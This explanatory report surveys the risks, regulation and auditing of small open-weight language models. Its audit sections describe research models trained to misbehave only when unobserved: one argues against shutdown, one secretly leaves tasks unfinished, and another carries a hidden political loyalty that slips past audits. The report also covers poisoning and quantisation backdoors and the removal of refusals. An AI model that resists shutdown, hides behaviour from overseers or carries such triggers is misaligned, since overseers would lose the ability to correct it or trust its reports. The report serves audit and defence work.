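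A developer can't take back a release, so it has to look for dangers beforehand and assume that users will remove the safeguards. Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not placed in its high-risk category. Compared with other open models, it added little in biology and did not clearly advance what was possible. This kind of test is convincing only if the developer tries as hard as a real attacker would, and later attackers may have better methods.

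### Evidence of actual harm

There is little direct evidence of harm from small open language models. That is only mildly reassuring, because no one can log what people do with them. Investigators usually see the result, such as a fraudulent email or a break-in, and may never learn which model the perpetrator used.

The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said they were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

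This evidence supports both sides of the argument about open weights. Attackers use open models, and the developers of those models can't ban them. But accounts and bans did not keep attackers away from other models either, because attackers could use resold access. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all the attacks, effort is probably better spent on those precautions than on restricting small models. Many organisations neglect them, however, and faster attacks give these organisations less time to catch up.

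The open models that help attackers most are probably not small. GLM 5.3, for instance, is far too large for a phone or ordinary laptop. In an October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. The experiment tested the model's ability to build attacks and did not measure actual harm.

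An 8-billion-parameter model might match GLM 5.3 in a little over three years. This assumes that GLM 5.3 is about as large as GLM 5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, so the size required for the same ability would have to halve about six and a half times. It also assumes one halving every six months, the approximate rate on MMLU-Pro. The estimate is very rough, because small models are weak at long sequences of actions and may improve at them at a different rate.

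Image models provide clearer evidence that running a model locally can leave its provider unable to detect or stop serious abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (2023), a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month, and judged that nearly 3,000 of them broke UK law on child sexual abuse material. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline with no chance of detection. Abuse of small language models is also hard to detect when they run locally, though the kind of harm is different.

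### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training text

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They used a list of terms to flag documents, then checked the flagged ones with a trained classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

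On questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did little better than guessing, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biothreat text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training did.

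Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model stores a fact well only after training on it many times. This helps explain why an attacker has to supply a lot of text to replace what the filter removed. Removing a refusal is easier because the knowledge it withheld is still in the weights.

Filtering has limits, though. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and on-device retrieval can put such information there. Someone with enough text and computing power could also continue training beyond the amount tested. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone do harm in practice.

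Another 2025 experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

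The model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment does not show how well the filter would work on a stronger model.

Filtering training data suits small models in some ways, because they have less room for rare facts and removing a narrow subject takes away little that users want. It is much less promising against hacking or fraud, which rely mostly on ordinary programming and persuasive writing. A small model distilled from a teacher that learned from unfiltered text could also pick up some of the removed knowledge from the teacher's answers, so the developer would need to filter those too.

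### Which laws reach a small model

The EU AI Act regulates both general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and products built with them. The Act defines these models by how general they are. Because that is hard to measure, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk".

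The table applies the usual estimate, six operations per parameter for each training token, to models whose figures are public.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10^23? | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 7.4 × 10^21 | No | 0.07% |
| LFM2.5-230M | 3.9 × 10^22 | No | 0.4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 2.2 × 10^23 | Yes | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | 7% |

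LFM3-1.7B's training compute is a little over twice the lower threshold and about 1/45 of the higher one, 10^25. A small model is unlikely to reach the higher threshold by accident. Even a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens, several times as many as any model in the table used.

For a model between the two thresholds, the Act requires the developer to:

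- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A developer is exempt from the documentation duties in the first two points if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

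Under the guidelines, a model can qualify for the exemption only if its licence allows anyone to use, change and share it. A licence that requires some commercial users to get separate permission generally does not qualify, so LFM3's LFM Open License probably fails the test. Liquid AI would then have all four duties if it offers the model in the EU. Gemma 4 has a better claim to the exemption because Google released it under Apache 2.0, which allows all three uses.

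Most people who fine-tune a small model don't take on these duties, even though fine-tuning is the step at which refusals are easiest to remove. Under the guidelines, they count as the developer of a new general-purpose model only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. For LFM3-1.7B, a third is about 7 × 10^22 operations. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 10^18 operations, or roughly one seventy-thousandth of that threshold.

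The AI Act's heavier duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Other parts of the AI Act can apply to a product because of what it does, whatever the size of the model inside it. For example, a system that screens job applicants counts as high-risk.

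### Is computation a good place to draw the line?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, regulators can check the figure fairly easily, and models trained with more computation are generally more capable. Because the computation is expensive, the rules also fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler do not think a threshold alone should decide which precautions a developer must take.

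In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support such thresholds. Better data, better training methods and longer reasoning improve what a model can do without adding much to its pre-training compute. Distillation is a particular problem because the simple compute estimate for a student model leaves out the large amount of compute that went into its teacher.

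A rule based on training computation will also tend to make the opposite error, treating heavily trained small models as more capable than they are. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 9-billion-parameter model could match LFM3-1.7B's predicted loss with about 10^22 training operations, a tenth of the lower EU threshold. Yet only LFM3-1.7B would count as general-purpose under the Commission's test, though the guidelines allow some exceptions.

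This matters little at 10^23, where the main consequence is paperwork. The 10^25 threshold matters more because it is used to identify models that pose a systemic risk. It works reasonably well for now, since the most dangerous abilities still appear first in models that take a great deal of computation, but it will work less well as smaller models catch up. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its abilities are comparable to those of models above the threshold. However, the Commission would probably classify an open-weight model only after people had downloaded it, and the developer could not get the copies back.

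## Who can audit a small model, and what can an audit show?

Anyone with a good graphics card can examine a small open-weight model more closely than most outside experts can examine a leading closed one. They can follow its internal calculations and retrain it to see what changes. But they can't learn from the weights what text the developer used for training, and their findings apply only to the copy they tested.

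An audit is a structured attempt to find out what a model does and what harm it could cause. How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model.

| Access | Example | What an examiner can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | GPT-6.2 Astra | How the model answers the prompts the examiner tries | Behaviour that needs an unusual prompt |
| Replies and measurements of the device | Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced | Also its memory, power use and parts of its design | What the weights do |
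| Weights | Gemma 4 E4B | Also the internal activity behind a reply, and the effect of retraining | The training text |
| Weights, training data and code | Olmicro | Also where a behaviour came from | How people use their copies |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the first level black-box access and the third white-box access. It uses "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built and deployed a model, including its data, code and internal test results. Its categories don't include measuring a device, which is possible only when the model runs on hardware the examiner can obtain.

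### What replies can establish

The main argument against relying on a model's replies is that there are too many possible prompts to test. Gemma 4's vocabulary allows about 10^54 different ten-token prompts. If an examiner tries 1,000 typical requests and sees no harmful reply, the usual statistical rule implies that the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Even a much larger sample may miss harmful behaviour that depends on a particular phrase.

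Casper and colleagues add that an examiner who sees only a model's replies can't tell whether they reflect the model itself or the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this lets auditors test the system as it behaves in practice. Someone who studies only the weights may accurately describe a model that nobody uses in that form. This is a good reason to test the finished product as well, but it doesn't answer the objection about rare prompts.

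A model's replies can also reveal a little about how its developer built it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from its recall of obscure facts, to within a factor of about three, although Benjamin and Lawrence distrust the method for the largest closed models. If two models give the same wrong answers to obscure questions, they probably share weights or a training history.

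The probability of each token would reveal more. In *On Model Control & Metadata*, a developer asked Apple whether it planned to expose them. The engineer who replied pointed to a tool for testing open models that developers have converted to run on Apple devices.

### Apple's model, measured from outside

The technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's previous on-device model. Apple announced the next generation in June 2026 and promised another report "later this summer". The announcement covered the training data in one short paragraph, which listed public, licensed, open-source and synthetic data among the sources. Apple's own staff rated the models' text replies, but Apple published those ratings only for the smaller AFM 3 Core and the server models. For the 20-billion-parameter Core Advanced, it published only voice and dictation results.

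In late October 2026, Simon found that Apple had still published no model card (the page on which a developer describes a model) for Core Advanced, and set out to write one. To respect Apple's ban on reverse engineering, Simon opened no model files, copied nothing out of memory and left the Mac's security protections on. Simon gathered evidence with tools supplied with macOS and Apple's public commands. One of these tools traced the position and size of file reads, but not their contents. Simon also compared how the model counted tokens, and ran open models on the same MacBook Pro.

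The measurements revealed a good deal:

- Of the 2.0 GiB of memory in use after a long request, the safety models took 0.7 GiB.
- The experts, the parts of the model that the Mac loads as needed, sit in a 4.95 GB file. If it contains all 20 billion parameters, as Simon concludes, each takes up about 2 bits, half of what a common 4-bit format would need.
- The model chooses its experts again about every 32 tokens.
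- The work runs on the Mac's neural processor, which drew about 4 watts while the graphics processor stayed idle.
- The safety models have their own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens.

The model came last of four in mathematics, but this is weak evidence because Simon used only 20 problems. The result is also unsurprising, because Apple tells developers in its guide to avoid using the model for basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning. The memory and file measurements are more valuable, because Apple had not published them. Simon labelled guesses as assumptions and released the scripts and data, so other Mac owners can repeat the work, at least until Apple changes the model.

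But file sizes and power readings can't show what the model learned. Simon could not tell from them, for example, what rules the safety models apply or what Google contributed. Apple says it built the models "in collaboration with Google". According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple executives said the models contain none of the Gemini assistant, while *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled them from unspecified Gemini models. Both could be true, because a model can be distilled from another without containing any of it. The only link to Google that Simon could measure was the tokenizer, which has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3's. That tokenizer is public, so the match is weak evidence of how Apple trained the model.

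*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) analysed 1,137 of Apple's model files from phones, tablets, Macs and Apple TV software without running them. The files included many small classifiers as well as larger models, and spanned nine generations of Apple's file format. All came from systems older than the one Simon tested, so the inventory doesn't cover Core Advanced.

None of this detective work is necessary with Gemma 4. Google published the design, and anyone can open the file and check it.

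### Looking inside the weights

An examiner who has the weights can search much more efficiently for prompts that produce harmful replies. Software can calculate how a small change to each token of the prompt would affect the probability of a harmful reply, then use the result to choose the next prompt. The examiner can also train the model to stop refusing, to find out what information it can produce without its refusals.

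Interpretability tools help explain what happens inside a model. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, in which many ideas overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes one feature that responds to wording typical of online scams. Researchers can also turn features up. Gemma normally replies that it has no personal preferences, but with its "pirate" features turned up, it said its favourite activity was plundering. This change in the reply is stronger evidence that the features affect behaviour than seeing them active alongside it.

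Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, and its tools have more than a trillion parameters in total. Most outside groups lack the resources to build such tools, but they can use these. People can browse the largest model's features on Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page without special hardware.

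Small models still have an advantage. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that tracing a calculation through the layers can take very large resources in bigger models. One tool for this, the cross-layer transcoder, is available only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The tools are also specific to Gemma 3, so Gemma 4 would need its own. The team that made them has given lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, although it still expects them to be useful. For now, these tools are better at giving an examiner leads than at proving a model safe.

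### Finding a planted behaviour

Retraining a model can reveal behaviour that prompts miss. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions said nobody would review the replies. For example, one left out obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. Each had a control version without the hidden behaviour.

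The researchers first tried ten prompting attacks, such as writing the opening words of a bad reply for the model to continue. They collected 100 replies from each model for each attack. The bad behaviour appeared about as often in the controls as in the models where it was hidden.

They then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, allowing only a small, random share of the parameters to change. When that share was 5%, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. This is likely because the behaviour was already in the weights, so a small change could bring it out, while the control had to learn it from scratch. Both models learn the behaviour when too many parameters can change, so the difference disappears, and neither learns it when too few can.

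An examiner of a real model won't have a perfect control, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. They compared the results using

recovered share = score with limited training ÷ score with all parameters training

Four of the five models nearly reached their full score on their own hidden behaviour and fell well short on the other behaviours. The exception was a model that secretly left tasks unfinished.

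The method also worked on an ordinary model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's output sometimes includes false claims to have run code, but only in response to prompts that are hard to find. The researchers trained a small adapter instead of the model. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier search had not found either of the last two behaviors in the model.

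The method's main weakness is that the examiner has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it. The examples don't need to match the behaviour exactly, since related ones were enough to distinguish seven altered models, made by another group, from the original Qwen3-14B. But Kane and colleagues chose those seven because their behaviour was already fairly visible, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

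Small size makes such experiments cheap. The comparison with Qwen3-14B took 70 short training runs for each behaviour. If each example has 500 tokens, the runs need less than two hours of computation on an H100, which costs about $5 at the October 2026 rental price. Generating and judging the replies costs extra. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need at least 40 H100s just to hold its weights at 16 bits.

White-box access doesn't guarantee success, however. *AuditBench* (2026), the source of those seven altered models, gave an AI agent different tools and counted how often it identified a hidden behaviour. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models but left it at around 34% for another. The best black-box tools, which gave the agent more help with questioning the model, did better than any white-box tool. This weakens the case for current white-box tools, but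 someone with the weights can use both kinds.

Average success across all the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. A clean result is therefore only mildly reassuring. If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to 5% at the higher success rate, and to 8% at the lower.

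### What the training data adds

A more specific trigger is even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that did not. Otherwise they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

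Lamerton and Roger tested whether audits could detect models' hidden loyalty to a politician. Five ways of questioning the models failed to reveal it, even when the questioner knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour, and an automated auditing agent did no better. When the questioner knew the politician's name, asking directly exposed the loyalty in 10–17% of replies. The loyalty was about as hard to detect in the smallest model as in the largest, so being small enough to run at home does not make a model easy to audit. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods.

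Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms. At that rate, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one harmful example.

Sampling the training data would not catch a rarer problem. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment in which about 250 documents planted in the pre-training data were enough to put a hidden trigger into models with up to 13 billion parameters. At 1,000 tokens each, those documents would make up about one millionth of the 260 billion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor would have to search the whole collection. *Deep Ignorance* reports doing this with little computation for text on biological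 threats, but the researchers knew what they were looking for.

The weights can't replace the training data in an audit, because they are far too small to contain it. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, LFM3-1.7B could hold about 425 MB. Its 22 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, would fill roughly 88 TB, which is about 200,000 times as much. A model that recites a document has almost certainly trained on that text, but it may also have trained on documents it can't recite.

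Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most small models, which is a serious gap in their openness. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Google filtered the training text for personal and unsafe material, but outsiders can't check what the filter missed. Even though Gemma's weights are public, Google's account of the training data is no more useful to them than Apple's account of the data for its own models.

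An examiner who has the data and code can test where a behaviour came from most directly by removing some suspicious documents, training the model again and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Pre-training the smallest Olmicro model again would cost around $530 on H100s rented at the October price. The examiner can also use retraining to check whether the published data produced the published model.

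### Traits that come from a teacher

An auditor who has all of a model's training data may still not be able to tell where a trait came from. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that strongly preferred owls write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too. The lists never mentioned owls, so an examiner who read them would have found nothing wrong. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models, which makes this kind of transfer less likely between a large model and a separately trained small one. But ordinary distillation can still pass on a teacher model's errors and biases through its answers.

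An auditor therefore needs to know which teacher the developer used, but the developer may have removed some of the evidence. One obvious clue is a model calling itself by another model's name, but the Gemma team removed training examples of mistaken self-identification. Researchers have started to build detectors, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites one that identified distillation with more than 94% accuracy from how a mixture-of-experts model routes inputs to its experts.

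### When the tested copy is not the one in use

An audit of an open model covers one file, but people may use thousands of variations of it. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone, and testing them all for a single behaviour would cost more than $850,000 even at $5 a model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* shows that some altered copies may exist on only one phone, where no auditor will see them.

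Compression creates more versions of a model. Google alone released Gemma 4 at full precision and in two kinds of quantised format. A compressed copy can also behave differently from the original. For example, the 1-bit Bonsai performed much worse than its original on tool use.

An attacker can also exploit the difference between a model's full-precision and quantised versions, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). With a scale of 0.10, every weight between about 0.35 and 0.45 is stored as 4. The attacker can first train a harmful model, then adjust its weights within such ranges until the full-precision version behaves well. Anyone who quantises that version gets the harmful model back. In one experiment, the quantised model wrote insecure code while the full-precision version seemed safe, so an examiner who tested only the full-precision download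 would have approved it.

Hosted open models have a similar problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a test in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama gave replies that did not match those from Meta's own weights. It also cites a study in which statistical tests on the replies missed quantisation about half the time.

Auditors can avoid this problem by testing the exact file that people will run. They can publish the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that anyone with a copy can check that it is the file that was audited. Apple and Google can replace their built-in models in an update, so an audit of one may soon be out of date.

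### The model without its use

The weights don't show an auditor how people use the model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Google is committed to "monitoring downstream model usage", but Google can't see the requests that people make to a copy on their own laptops. An auditor can't see them either, and has to guess which instructions, documents and languages the model will be given. Those guesses matter because in Ren's test of a clinical assistant, two ways of describing the same patient led to very different answers.

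A cloud provider sees both the model and its use, so it could count how often harmful replies occur in practice, while an outside auditor can only estimate this from test prompts. But the provider may publish neither the weights nor the counts. According to Casper and colleagues, the access needed for a rigorous audit includes deployment details and internal test results, which an open-weight release doesn't supply either.

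An organisation that runs its own open model could give an examiner both the model file and a record of requests and replies. A clinic, for example, already has the file and could keep the record with its patients' consent.
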